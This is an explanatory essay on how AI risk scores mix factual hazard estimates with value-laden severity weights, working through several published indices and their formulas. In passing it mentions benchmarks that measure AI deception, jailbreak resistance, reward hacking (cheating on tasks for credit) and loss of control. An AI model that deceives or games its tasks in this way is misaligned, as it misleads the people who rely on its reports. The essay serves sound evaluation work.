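# Separating hazard estimates from value judgements in AI risk scores

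## What an AI risk score is made of

An AI risk score is a number or grade for the danger posed by an AI system or a particular use of one. Regulators use these scores to decide which systems need strict rules, and companies use them to decide which problems to fix first. Most start from a similar idea of risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a composite of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk over time, builds its mathematics on that definition. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI an older product-safety standard that combines the probability of harm with its severity.

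"Severity" can mean the amount of harm, which can be counted, or how bad that harm is, which is a value judgement. A score that combines the two is hard to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability (how hard the hazard is to detect or predict). If each factor runs from 1 to 4, as the maximum suggests, a score of 16 could belong to a frequent, grave and easily spotted hazard (4 × 4 × 1) or to a rare, grave and hidden one (1 × 4 × 4). The provider calculates severity by adding the hazard's duration to its speed of onset. This formula omits the number of people hurt and gives a point of duration the same weight as a point of speed, a weighting that no test of the AI system could show to be right or wrong.

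### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, consequence, severity

People who work on floods and earthquakes have had longer to agree on their terms. The UN General Assembly adopted a common set in February 2017, which the UN's disaster office, UNDRR, publishes as *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* (2017). PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* gives a version of these terms that defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the people, housing and other assets in the hazard's path, and vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to it. A river that floods an empty plain is a hazard without exposure. The same flood does less harm in a town of raised houses than in one where people sleep in basements, because the first town is less vulnerable.

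*AI Risk Assessment*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, applies these terms from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to AI. Its hazards include opaque models, biased data and mistakes in coding or supervision. Vulnerability covers people's income, health, age and education, and also the lack of a body able to oversee the system. The paper adds a fourth element, response, for existing safeguards such as data-protection law.

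Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to screen 200,000 claims a year. The hazard is a fault that makes the system reject valid claims. The exposure is the 200,000 claimants. Their vulnerability depends on whether they have savings and whether they can get a human to review their case. The consequence might be that 4,000 people are wrongly refused a benefit and 1,000 of them miss a rent payment. These figures are invented, but an auditor could check the real ones.

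Disaster specialists mostly use "severity" for the size of an event, as when PreventionWeb contrasts frequent low-severity events with rarer high-severity ones. Writers on AI are less consistent. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that they often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whereas a risk also involves how likely and how severe the harm would be. Confusing the terms affects how risk is estimated in practice. Touzet and colleagues criticise most public attempts to estimate AI risk for stopping at measuring what a model can do. A high score on a test of hacking skill is evidence about a hazard, but to estimate the risk, an analyst also needs to know who would use the model, against which targets, and how the attack would cause damage.

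### Probability, amount and worth

For building or judging a score, the vocabulary reduces to three quantities.

A **hazard estimate** is an empirical estimate of how likely a defined harmful event is over a stated period. It depends on both how the event is defined and how long the period is. The EU's AI Act, like the standards above, describes risk as a combination of probability and severity, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability can look tiny or large depending on which event the analyst picks. If one chatbot conversation in a million causes harm, the risk per conversation is negligible, but among ten million conversations a year, about ten will cause harm, and a year with no harm is very unlikely.

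A **consequence estimate** is an empirical estimate of how much harm of each kind the event would do. It is expressed in **natural units**, in which people can count a harm before anyone values it, such as deaths, dollars lost or people wrongly refused a benefit. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, measures the severity of each category of harm in currency, hours of outage or persons affected. It states probabilities separately, per request, session or transaction. The expected loss is then in a recognisable unit, such as dollars per transaction.

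A **severity weight** is a number that expresses a value judgement about how much one unit of a harm matters compared with a unit of another. Any two weights imply an **exchange rate**, which is the amount of one harm that counts the same in the score as a given amount of another. This rate exists even if it isn't stated in the score's documentation.

The usual way to join the three is **expected harm**, the probability of each outcome times its severity, summed over all outcomes:

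expected harm = Σ p(ω) × [w₁h₁(ω) + w₂h₂(ω) + …]

Here p(ω) is the probability of outcome ω, h₁(ω) is the amount of the first kind of harm in that outcome (deaths, say), and w₁ is the weight on one unit of it. If the weights are the same in every outcome, they can move outside the sum:

expected harm = w₁ × (expected deaths) + w₂ × (expected dollars lost) + …

This algebra makes the separation practical because an analyst can finish estimating expected deaths and expected losses without choosing any weights, and readers can then apply their own.

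The consequence part of a risk score, like the likelihood part, involves a factual estimate. For example, how many people would die if an attacker used AI to poison a city's water depends on the dose, the number of people who drink it and the state of the hospitals. If two analysts give different death tolls, they disagree about facts, and one of them may be wrong. Values enter when somebody decides how much those deaths matter compared with another harm.

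The size of a consequence is only partly an empirical matter, because somebody has to choose which harms to count and where a harm begins. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from risk science that includes this choice, since it defines risk in terms of consequences for "something that humans value". The paper's example is AI tools that screen job applicants. A common legal rule of thumb treats a hiring process as unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Anyone with the hiring records can calculate the ratio, but the 80% threshold comes from legal precedent, and Wilson and colleagues know of no evidence that it marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. They classify this as a lack of knowledge, which seems only partly right, because more hiring data would not by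 itself settle how unequal a process may be before it counts as unfair.

Novelli and colleagues object more broadly that risk assessment "is not a neutral tool", because it reflects a community's appetite for risk and how that community balances competing interests. Much of what they describe is setting weights and acceptable levels of risk, so one can accept their point and still want the number of people harmed to be reported separately.

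### Two risks and two rankings

Ana and Ben are comparing two hypothetical risks from AI over the coming year. Risk A is a 20% chance of a wave of AI-assisted fraud that costs its victims $5 billion. Risk B is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people. Ana and Ben have read the same evidence and accept all four numbers, but Ana would give up $1 million to avoid one death, and Ben would give up $13 million.

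| | Risk A (fraud) | Risk B (deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a year | 20% | 1% |
| Harm if it happens | $5 billion | 10,000 deaths |
| Expected harm in natural units | $1 billion | 100 deaths |
| Ana's score, at $1 million per death | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Ben's score, at $13 million per death | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |

Ana scores the fraud ten times as high as the deaths, while Ben ranks the deaths first. They already agree on the facts about fraud and attacks, so more research on either would not explain their disagreement. They rank the risks differently because their weights fall on opposite sides of the **break-even weight**, the weight at which two risks score the same. Here it is $1 billion divided by 100 deaths, or $10 million per death. Anyone who values avoiding a death at less than that ranks A higher, and anyone who values it at more ranks B higher.

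Ben's figure is close to official practice. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the value that the department's analysts use when a regulation or investment would prevent deaths. It stands at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, and it was $13.2 million for 2023. For 2016 it was $9.9 million and for 2017 it was $10.2 million, so an analyst who followed the guidance would have ranked the fraud first with one year's figure and the deaths first with the next. (Part of that rise is inflation. An analyst who also restated the $5 billion in each year's prices would find the crossing in a different year, or might not find one.)

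Evidence can still change a ranking, and the separate numbers show how far a probability would have to move to do so. Ana would move B to the top only if its probability rose from 1% to more than 10%. Ben's ranking would reverse after a much smaller change, if the probability of B fell below about 0.77%. Few people could claim to estimate the chance of a rare attack that precisely, so Ben has good reason to pay for better estimates before acting on his ranking. Ana has much less reason to. Neither could work this out from a published table that gave A 77 points and B 100.

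The example assumes that both people rank risks by expected harm, but someone who especially dreads a single large disaster might not. It also counts the whole $5 billion as harm, although fraud moves money to criminals and does not destroy it. Deciding whether a criminal's gain should offset a victim's loss is another value judgement, though most people would make it without much hesitation.

### The 1983 Red Book

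The practice of separating the two kinds of question owes much to American chemical regulation. In the 1970s federal agencies had to rule on substances such as asbestos, saccharin and formaldehyde, often with little evidence, and critics attacked their methods for estimating risk. Some critics wanted a separate organisation to do the scientific work instead of the regulators. Congress asked for a study of the idea, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known to regulators as the Red Book.

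The committee behind it distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessment uses facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. It has up to four steps: finding out whether a substance causes a health effect, estimating how the probability of the effect changes with the dose, estimating how many people receive what dose, and combining these into an expected number of cases. Management is the choice among possible regulations, which the committee thought necessarily involves value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable and what cost of control is reasonable.

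The committee recommended a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities but advised against housing them in separate organisations. It found no clear advantage in any one administrative structure, and it feared that a separate body would respond less well to regulators' needs. It thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which reorganisation would not fix. Where data are missing, an assessor has to choose what to assume, such as which mathematical curve to use to estimate the effects of low doses from those of high ones. The committee accepted that policy as well as science may guide that choice. A later committee of the same Council still criticised the division between the two activities in 1996.

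The distinction spread widely. D. Warner North, a member of the committee that wrote the 1983 Red Book, said in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the book's description of the elements of assessment and management was perhaps its most reproduced part. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, says it has built principles from the Red Book into its practice. Touzet and colleagues make a similar distinction for advanced AI. They set out methods for estimating risk and leave policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate.

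The Red Book supports the line drawn above between estimates and value judgements, since its assessors estimate both the probability of illness and the number of people who fall ill. But their task was easier than building an AI risk score, because they dealt mostly with cancer and could add up cases without deciding what a case is worth. The comparison with money could wait until the management stage. An AI score that covers fraud, deaths and wrongful refusals of benefits has no common unit for these harms. Its builder needs severity weights to calculate a total, so part of the score is assessment and part is management.

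### Why people want a single number

Many published AI scores are **composite indices** rather than estimates of expected harm. A composite index is a single number made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. The formula that combines them, such as a sum or a product, is the **aggregation rule**. The standard guide to building these indices is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's research centre. It covers rankings of countries on topics such as competitiveness and innovation, and cites a review that had found more than 160 composite indicators by 2006.

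Most people find one number easier to interpret than a long table, and they can follow it from year to year. A single number also attracts the attention of journalists and, through them, politicians. The handbook describes a standing dispute between "aggregators", who think that a summary number can capture something real and wins attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary. It does not try to settle the dispute, but it warns that an index can hide serious failings in one dimension, and it concedes that building one depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on accepted scientific rules.

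Even people who assess each component of a risk carefully tend to combine the components into a total. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticise current AI assessments for undocumented assumptions about which risks matter most. In their method, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A software tool then compiles the results into a report card with aggregated estimates.

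The non-aggregators are right that nobody can derive the weights from the data, but refusing to publish a total does not get rid of them. Suppose an official can afford to halve either Risk A or Risk B, at the same cost, but not both. Halving A prevents an expected $500 million of losses, and halving B prevents an expected 50 deaths. If the official ranks by expected harm and picks A, the choice implies a value of at most $10 million per death avoided, even if no document states that figure.

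## Finding the weights in published AI risk indices

A reader can work out the exchange rates between inputs in a published index much as one can infer the price the official puts on a death. The reader makes one input worse and calculates how much another must improve to keep the score the same. This requires only the formula and the range of each input, which the reader can usually find by asking four questions.

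1. What does the index measure? It could be the probability of an event, an amount of harm, a model's results on a test, or the way a company behaves. Test results and company policies are evidence about risk, but they are not estimates of it.
2. How does it scale each input? Somebody has to convert the raw results to a common range, such as 0 to 100, and that choice fixes what one point means.
3. What weights does it apply? Equal weights count as weights, and anything the designers left out has a weight of zero.
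4. How does it combine the parts? In a sum, a good result on one part makes up for a bad result on another at a constant rate. In a product, halving any factor halves the score, and a zero anywhere wipes it out. If the score is simply the worst part, nothing makes up for that part.

Scaling is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose an index rates deaths and money from 0 to 10 and adds the two ratings with equal weights. If a 10 stands for 1,000 deaths or $1 billion, one point is 100 deaths or $100 million, so the index values a death at $1 million, which was Ana's figure. If the designer then raises the top of the money scale to $10 billion, perhaps because the data include one very large fraud, the value of a death becomes $10 million. The designer could truthfully describe both versions as equally weighted.

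### Equal weights in a plain average

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, publishes a Risk Index for leading AI models with about the simplest formula possible. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explained when the index came out in late 2025, it is the average of a model's results on six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer:

Risk Index = (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆) / 6

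One test measures how much a model helps with biology questions whose answers could be used for research or weapons. Another measures how well an AI agent resists jailbreaking, or being tricked into ignoring its safeguards. A third detects overconfidence by comparing a model's stated confidence on difficult academic questions with its accuracy. MASK tests how readily a model gives deliberately false answers under pressure. The other two, Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm, test for deception and intentionally harmful actions in text-based scenarios and games.

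At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, 33.6, and the newsletter called it the safest frontier model. The average is not enough to support that claim, because it is not the probability of any event or an amount of harm, and it would fall even if the model's only change were better calibration on exam questions.

Each test has a weight of one sixth, so a six-point rise in help with dangerous biology questions adds one point to the index, and a six-point fall in exam overconfidence cancels it. Few people would be likely to accept that trade if asked directly, but nobody had to, because it followed from the list of tests. The list also gives a third of the weight to behaviour in text-based scenarios and games, and none to skill at hacking. If the designers added a second biology test, biology's share would rise from one sixth to two sevenths, even though the tests would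 still be weighted equally.

Small changes in such weights can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, one model scores 60 on the biology test and 20 on each of the other five, for an average of 26.7. A second model scores 10 on biology and 32 on each of the others, for an average of 28.3. The index would rank the first as safer. But if the biology test counted for 1.2 times as much as each other test, the two would tie, and with any greater weight on biology the second would rank as safer.

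Equal weights are easy to explain, and a designer who commits to them cannot adjust them later to favour a particular developer. The Center also runs the tests itself, so its results for different models are comparable. Anyone with the six separate results can quickly apply other weights.

Another approach is to report separate results without combining them. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, lists results test by test. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, it gives 5.7% for chemical misuse safeguards, 6.2% for biological misuse safeguards and 8.0% for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get credit for it. The misuse figures are the chance that an attack breaks the safeguards within one attempt, while the reward-hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated. Their average, 6.6%, has no clear meaning because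 it combines two different kinds of measurement. Some weights remain in the separate results, because the reward-hacking figure is itself a mean over 25 scenarios and counts cheating the same in each, whatever is at stake.

### A weighted sum with a high floor

CORTEX is a framework that scores 29 kinds of AI failure, such as leaks of personal data and discriminatory decisions. Its designers, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, print their weights and a full table of inputs, so a reader can check nearly every step. The score has two stages:

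U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

L is likelihood, scored from 0 to 5, which the designers derive from how often each failure appears in a public database of AI incidents. I is impact, scored from 1 to 5. The constant k sets how sharply the curve bends. The other five variables are modifiers between 0 and 1 that describe the system and its setting: the sensitivity of the setting (C), regulatory oversight (G), technical exposure (T), the reach of the deployment (E) and the risk that remains after safeguards (R).

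Likelihood and impact together get 35% of the weight, and the modifiers get 65%. For a general-purpose chatbot, Muhammad and colleagues set the modifiers at 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. These contribute 0.4375 before anybody considers how often a failure happens or how much damage it does. Two kinds of failure in the table have a likelihood of 0, and both still score 0.438. Discriminatory outcomes, with the maximum for both likelihood and impact, score 0.770. All the variation in likelihood and impact fits into one third of the scale. (A likelihood of 0 here means few recorded incidents, not that the failure is impossible. The designers found two incidents of one and three of the other.)

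The floor is higher for other systems. With the modifiers the paper recommends for facial recognition in public surveillance, a failure with a likelihood of 0 scores 0.595. A breach of data-protection rules by the chatbot, with a likelihood of 1 and the maximum impact of 5, also scores 0.595. A dashboard that showed only the totals would give the same rank to a failure that has almost never been recorded and a more common one with the maximum impact.

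The stated weights can also mislead readers about what drives a ranking. In the chatbot's table, the modifiers are the same for all 29 failures, so likelihood and impact alone determine the order. If a reader compares the same failure in two systems, with the same likelihood and impact, any difference in score comes from the modifiers. The 0.35 doesn't describe how much likelihood and impact matter in either comparison.

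The modifier G in CORTEX seems to work in the wrong direction, because passing an external audit can raise the risk score. Under CORTEX's guidance, a company whose AI policies pass an external audit gets a G of 0.85 to 1.00, whereas one with documented but unaudited processes gets 0.75 to 0.90. C already covers the danger of the setting, and the EU AI Act's risk categories feed into both C and G, which weakens the possible defence that stricter oversight goes only to more dangerous systems. A better-audited company might also earn a lower R, but since G and R have the same weight, R would have to fall by as much as G rose to keep the score unchanged.

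The curve for U has a similar problem. It dampens combinations of high likelihood and high impact, although Muhammad and colleagues write that it amplifies them. When L × I rises from 0 to 5, U rises by 0.451, but when L × I rises from 20 to 25, U rises by only 0.041. A team could therefore lower its score eleven times as much by eliminating a minor risk, with an L × I of 5, as by reducing the worst risk from 25 to 20. Muhammad and colleagues suggest a higher k for fields with little appetite for risk, such as healthcare, but this flattens the top of the curve further, making the score even less sensitive to changes in the worst risks. The choice of k thus puts a judgement about risk appetite inside the term that looks most like a plain estimate, and its effect is the opposite of what cautious fields would want.

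CORTEX also runs 10,000 simulations of each score to show how uncertain it is. In the paper's example, the simulations vary likelihood by up to 10% of its value in either direction, so a likelihood of 0 stays at 0 in every run. The weights never vary, so the spread of results leaves out any disagreement about what matters.

### Products of ratings

The hazard score from 1 to 64 that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes belongs to the chip company NVIDIA. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give the company's full formula:

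risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four ratings is 0.5, 1 or 2, so the sum in each bracket runs from 1 to 4. Severity is 2.5 both for a permanent harm that builds up gradually (2 + 0.5) and for a transient harm that strikes instantly (0.5 + 2). The formula would therefore give the same severity to a person slowly and permanently losing their eyesight and to a screen going blank for a second without warning.

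The frequency scale compresses differences just as heavily. If "very low" meant one chance in 100,000 and "high" meant one in two, the probabilities would differ by a factor of 50,000 but the scores by only a factor of four. NVIDIA's table gives no numbers for its probability bands, so two engineers could use the same words for very different probabilities.

The document's sample entry for disinformation has a score of 49 before safeguards and 5 after three of them: blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and adding a hidden watermark to the output. No combination of values in the company's table gives 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. The entry is only a template, so the error probably did no harm, but it suggests that nobody calculated the score from the table.

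If the watermark changes disinformation from the hardest hazard to detect to an easy one, the last bracket can fall from 4 to 2.5, which cuts the score by 37.5%. Reducing the frequency from high to medium cuts it by 25%. Making false content easier to identify can therefore lower the score more than producing less of it, even if readers never check for the watermark and believe the content anyway. A better consequence estimate would record how many people the disinformation misled, and the watermark would lower the score only if that number fell.

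Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that people perceive risk differently. They conclude that engineers learn little from the exact size of an individual risk, and that comparisons between models and between types of risk are more useful. But those comparisons depend on the same point values.

Before this detailed assessment, NVIDIA uses a different aggregation rule. It rates each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three becomes the model's risk category. For example, a stock-monitoring camera in a shop that acts as an autonomous agent without user approval rates 1 for use, 1 for capabilities and 5 for autonomy. An average would give it 2.3, but NVIDIA's rule gives it 5, which requires approval from an independent committee. Low ratings can't offset a high one, but the ratings within each column still imply a comparison, since healthcare,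 transportation and politics share a 3 and defence gets a 4.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, also multiply ratings, to score models' answers to 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 fields, including chemistry, economics and law. Their formula is:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E is a rating from 1 to 4 of how completely someone could carry out the instructions in the answer. N is a rating from 1 to 4 of how much the answer adds to what is already easy to find in public.

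If an answer to a level-5 question has E and N ratings that add up to 4, it scores 5 × 4 / 8 = 2.5. An answer to a level-3 question with ratings that add up to 7 scores 3 × 7 / 8 = 2.625, so the benchmark counts it as slightly more harmful. Li and colleagues describe level 3 as covering serious legal violations and harm to individuals, and level 5 as covering catastrophes.

Three language models voted on the level of each question, and human experts settled only the ties and the cases where a model refused to vote. The definitions of the levels draw on safety standards from US workplace, emergency and military agencies, and on international lists of controlled substances. The definitions and votes determine which level a question belongs to, but not how much worse a level-5 harm is than a level-3 harm. Li and colleagues set that ratio themselves by using the level numbers as multipliers,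 which makes level 5 count for 5/3, or about 1.67, times as much as level 3.

The two answers would tie if level 5 counted for 1.75 times as much as level 3, which would mean giving it a value of 5.25 instead of 5. If each level stood for ten times the harm of the level below, the level-5 answer would score about 57 times as high as the other. The numbers 1 to 5 are a convenient way to label the order of the levels, but they are unlikely to measure the gaps between them.

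Adding E and N also lets a high rating on one scale offset a low rating on the other. An answer that a person could follow from start to finish but that repeats public information (E = 4, N = 1) scores the same as one that is new but unusable (E = 1, N = 4). An answer to a level-5 question that gets the lowest rating on both scales scores 1.25, which is more than the most dangerous possible answer to a level-1 question, which scores 1. Li and colleagues also report that AI research agents, which search for and combine information by themselves, had a mean score 32.3% higher than standard language models. That percentage also depends on the values of the levels, unless it is the same at every level.

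*SciHazard* contains some of the better evidence for rating the parts of a harm separately. Three doctoral candidates with subject expertise rated answers to 173 high-risk questions. When they gave each answer one overall harmfulness score, their agreement was 0.568 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When they rated E and N separately, it was 0.811 for E and 0.768 for N. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the unstated weights each expert gave to how usable an answer was and how much it revealed. We would expect this result if the experts largely agreed about the answers but disagreed about priorities.

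Agreement on the combined score was higher still, at 0.832. However, the formula now fixed the balance, so the score could not reflect any disagreement about it. The experts could agree perfectly on E and N and still reject the idea that a catastrophe is 1.67 times as bad as a harm to individuals.

### Capability set against safeguards

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, tracks models from 15 developers on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It publishes a Risk Index for each of four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index rises with a model's Capability Score, which is based on tests such as hacking exercises, and falls with its Safety Score, which is based on measures such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. The main value judgement is how far safeguards should offset capability.

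Two reasonable aggregation rules can rank the same models in opposite order. Suppose one model scores 90 for capability and 90 for safety, and a weaker one scores 30 and 60. If the index multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety, as a fraction of 100, the strong model's risk score is 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the weak one's is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If it adds the shortfall to capability instead, the strong model gets 100 and the weak one 70. Multiplying suits someone who thinks safeguards stop a share of all misuse. Adding suits someone who doubts that safeguards will hold against a determined attacker, and so wants capability to count even when they look good. Part of that dispute is factual, since testers can measure how often attackers get through, and the rest is about how much caution to apply to what the tests miss.

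The platform also offers a comparison that avoids the problem. Its Risk Pareto Frontier consists of the models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. For any model off the frontier, at least one other model is both more capable and less safe, and every sensible way of combining the scores will rate that other model as riskier. This is a case of **dominance**, in which one option is at least as harmful as another on every dimension and more harmful on at least one, so no choice of non-negative weights can reverse their order. However, the frontier does not rank the models on it. In the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, most of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They scored far higher on capability than other models, but their safety was about the same.

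That report gave the rise in the highest Risk Index over the previous year as 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These percentages cannot show which danger grew fastest, because each domain has its own tests, and a 50% rise on one set of tests need not mean more added harm than a 17% rise on another.

Which of the report's hacking test scores rose more depends on the scale. Over one year, the top score on a test of cyberattack knowledge rose from 68.9 to 88.0, and the top score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 25.0 to 40.0. The knowledge test had the larger rise in points (19.1 against 15), but the hacking challenges had the larger percentage rise (60% against 28%). Neither comparison shows how many more successful attacks to expect.

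The figures are also cumulative maximums. Each tracks the riskiest model so far, so it can never fall, even if every new model is safer than the last. This makes some sense for models that remain available, particularly those that anyone can download and keep, but less for models that their developers have withdrawn. The same report found that risk had stayed low in all four domains for the GPT and Claude families, which the maximums don't show.

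The index has changed since then. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a report for the first quarter of 2026 under a headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Reporting the two kinds of safety separately is more informative than reporting a rise or fall in one index. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, 2026, and on August 12 the newsletter's headline was that risk indices had risen severalfold. Because the jump followed so closely on the new version, it could reflect a change in the models or in the measurement. Scoring some older models with the new version would show whether the measurement changed their scores.

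### Colours and letter grades

Some indices publish categories instead of numbers. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, classified 57 AI tools for biology, rating 13 red and 15 amber. A colour is easy to act on and avoids the false precision of a score such as 0.595, but somebody still has to decide where amber ends and red begins, which depends partly on how much risk they will tolerate. A red tool may also be nearly identical to an amber one and very different from another red one. A scoring tool that RAND produced in 2026 gives a two-part score, so anyone who wants to turn it into a single category must also decide whether a low result on one part can offset a high result on the other.

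Readers may also mistake what letter grades measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose Summer edition came out in July, grades AI companies in several domains. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), described its subject as the efforts of eight leading companies to manage immediate harms and catastrophic risks. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveyed the companies about whistleblowing policies, outside testing before release, internal use of their models and other safety practices.

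These are facts about conduct, so a grade based on them is not an estimate of hazard or consequence. Suppose one company has a very capable model, thorough outside testing and strong protection for whistleblowers, and another has a weak model and no safety policies. The first should get the better grade, but its model might still pose the greater risk. Good conduct is closest to what Novelli and colleagues call response, the safeguards that reduce a risk, and nobody can work out the size of a risk from the safeguards alone.

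The index still involves weights, but the number of survey questions on each topic does not reveal them. The survey was only one source of evidence, and an expert panel reviewed the companies. The 2025 survey had 16 questions about whistleblowing, 9 about safety practices, frameworks and teams, 6 about outside testing and 3 about internal deployments. Whistleblowing would have made up almost half the total if each question had counted equally. When an index relies on expert grading, the weights depend partly on the reviewers' judgement, and an auditor would need each reviewer's grades and reasons to recover them.

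*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which also quotes NVIDIA's formula, is another assessment of conduct, specifically of what companies promise to do. It applies 65 weighted criteria to the safety policies of 12 companies. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The paper warns that a company may not do what its documents promise, and that the criteria record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A low score doesn't show that a company's models are more dangerous, because a company with less capable models may have had less reason to write a detailed policy.

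It also publishes a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion. A reader who disagrees with the weights can therefore recalculate the overall result from the individual scores, which is impossible when an index publishes only a letter or colour.

### Where the value judgements sit

| Index | What it measures | Where its main value judgements sit |
|---|---|---|
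| Center for AI Safety, Risk Index | Model behaviour on six tests | The choice of tests, and equal weights for a point on any of them |
| Gray Swan, hazard tracker | Model behaviour, test by test | The choice of tests, and equal weights for the 25 reward-hacking scenarios |
| CORTEX, by Muhammad and colleagues | Incident frequency, rated impact and the system's setting | The impact levels, the 65% weight on modifiers and the curve constant k |
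| NVIDIA's hazard score, by Simkin and colleagues | Rated frequency, duration, speed and ease of detection | The point values, and the omission of how many people a hazard hurts |
| SciHazard, by Li and colleagues | Danger of a question, refusal, and usability and novelty of the answer | The use of levels 1 to 5 as amounts, and equal weights for usability and novelty |
| Concordia AI, Risk Index | Capability and safety test results in four domains | How much safety offsets capability |
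| RAND and CLTR index | AI tools for biology | The boundaries between colours |
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Company conduct | The choice of indicators and the reviewers' own priorities |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Written commitments | The choice and weights of 65 criteria |

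## Estimating harm in natural units before valuing it

Most of the indices above begin with ratings or test results, and a reader who wants to know how many people may come to harm cannot recover that number from the score. An analyst can avoid the problem by finishing the estimate before choosing any weights. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the event, the period and the population at risk.
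2. Draw the chain of causes that leads from the AI system to the harm.
3. Estimate each link in the chain, with a range as well as a best guess.
4. Combine the links into a distribution for each kind of harm, in natural units.
5. Publish those distributions before any severity weight enters.

### Defining the event first

The chatbot described earlier harms someone in one conversation in a million, or about ten of its ten million conversations a year. Suppose 500,000 people have 20 of those conversations each. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one harm in the year is:

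1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%

The same facts give very different probabilities for other events:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A particular conversation causes harm | 0.0001% |
| A particular user comes to harm during the year | 0.002% |
| At least one harm occurs during the year | 99.995% |
| More than 20 harms occur during the year | about 0.16% |

All four are correct, but an engineer using NVIDIA's four-point frequency scale could give this chatbot a 1 or a 4, depending on which row they thought of.

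It also matters whether the harms are independent. Suppose they come from faulty updates instead, and each year has a 1% chance of an update that harms 1,000 people. The expected number of harms is still ten a year, but 99 years in 100 pass without any. An operator would prepare differently for ten cases every year than for a rare event that harms a thousand people, so step 4 calls for a distribution as well as an average.

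The definition also needs a baseline. Some people who follow a chatbot's bad medical advice would have followed the same advice from a website, and an estimate of the harm the chatbot adds should leave them out.

### Drawing the chain

In the benefits office described earlier, an AI system screens 200,000 claims a year. Suppose 80% of the claims are valid, the system wrongly rejects 2.5% of the valid ones, and a quarter of the people it rejects miss a rent payment as a result:

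200,000 × 0.80 × 0.025 × 0.25 = 1,000 missed rent payments

Each link needs different evidence. An audit of past decisions could supply the error rate, but only a survey of claimants would show how many missed their rent. If the error rate could be from 1% to 5%, and the share who miss rent from 10% to 40%, the estimate ranges from 160 to 3,200. Both links are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each link from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of estimates.

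The climate terms that Novelli and colleagues use help check for missing links, such as a quick appeal that would catch wrongful rejections. They also look for the drivers behind hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, and for risks from outside the system. A recession, for instance, would bring in more claims from people with less money saved. They criticise the 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act for sorting systems mainly by technology and area of use. That approach would put the same benefits software in the same category whether an office reviews every rejection or none.

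Their own measure of risk, which they call risk magnitude, also includes the trade-off among the values that a system affects. They assess it with a proportionality test from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which weighs those values against the restrictions that safeguards would place on them. This test turns harm into a rating. An analyst can use the climate terms to draw the chain and leave the test to whoever sets the weights.

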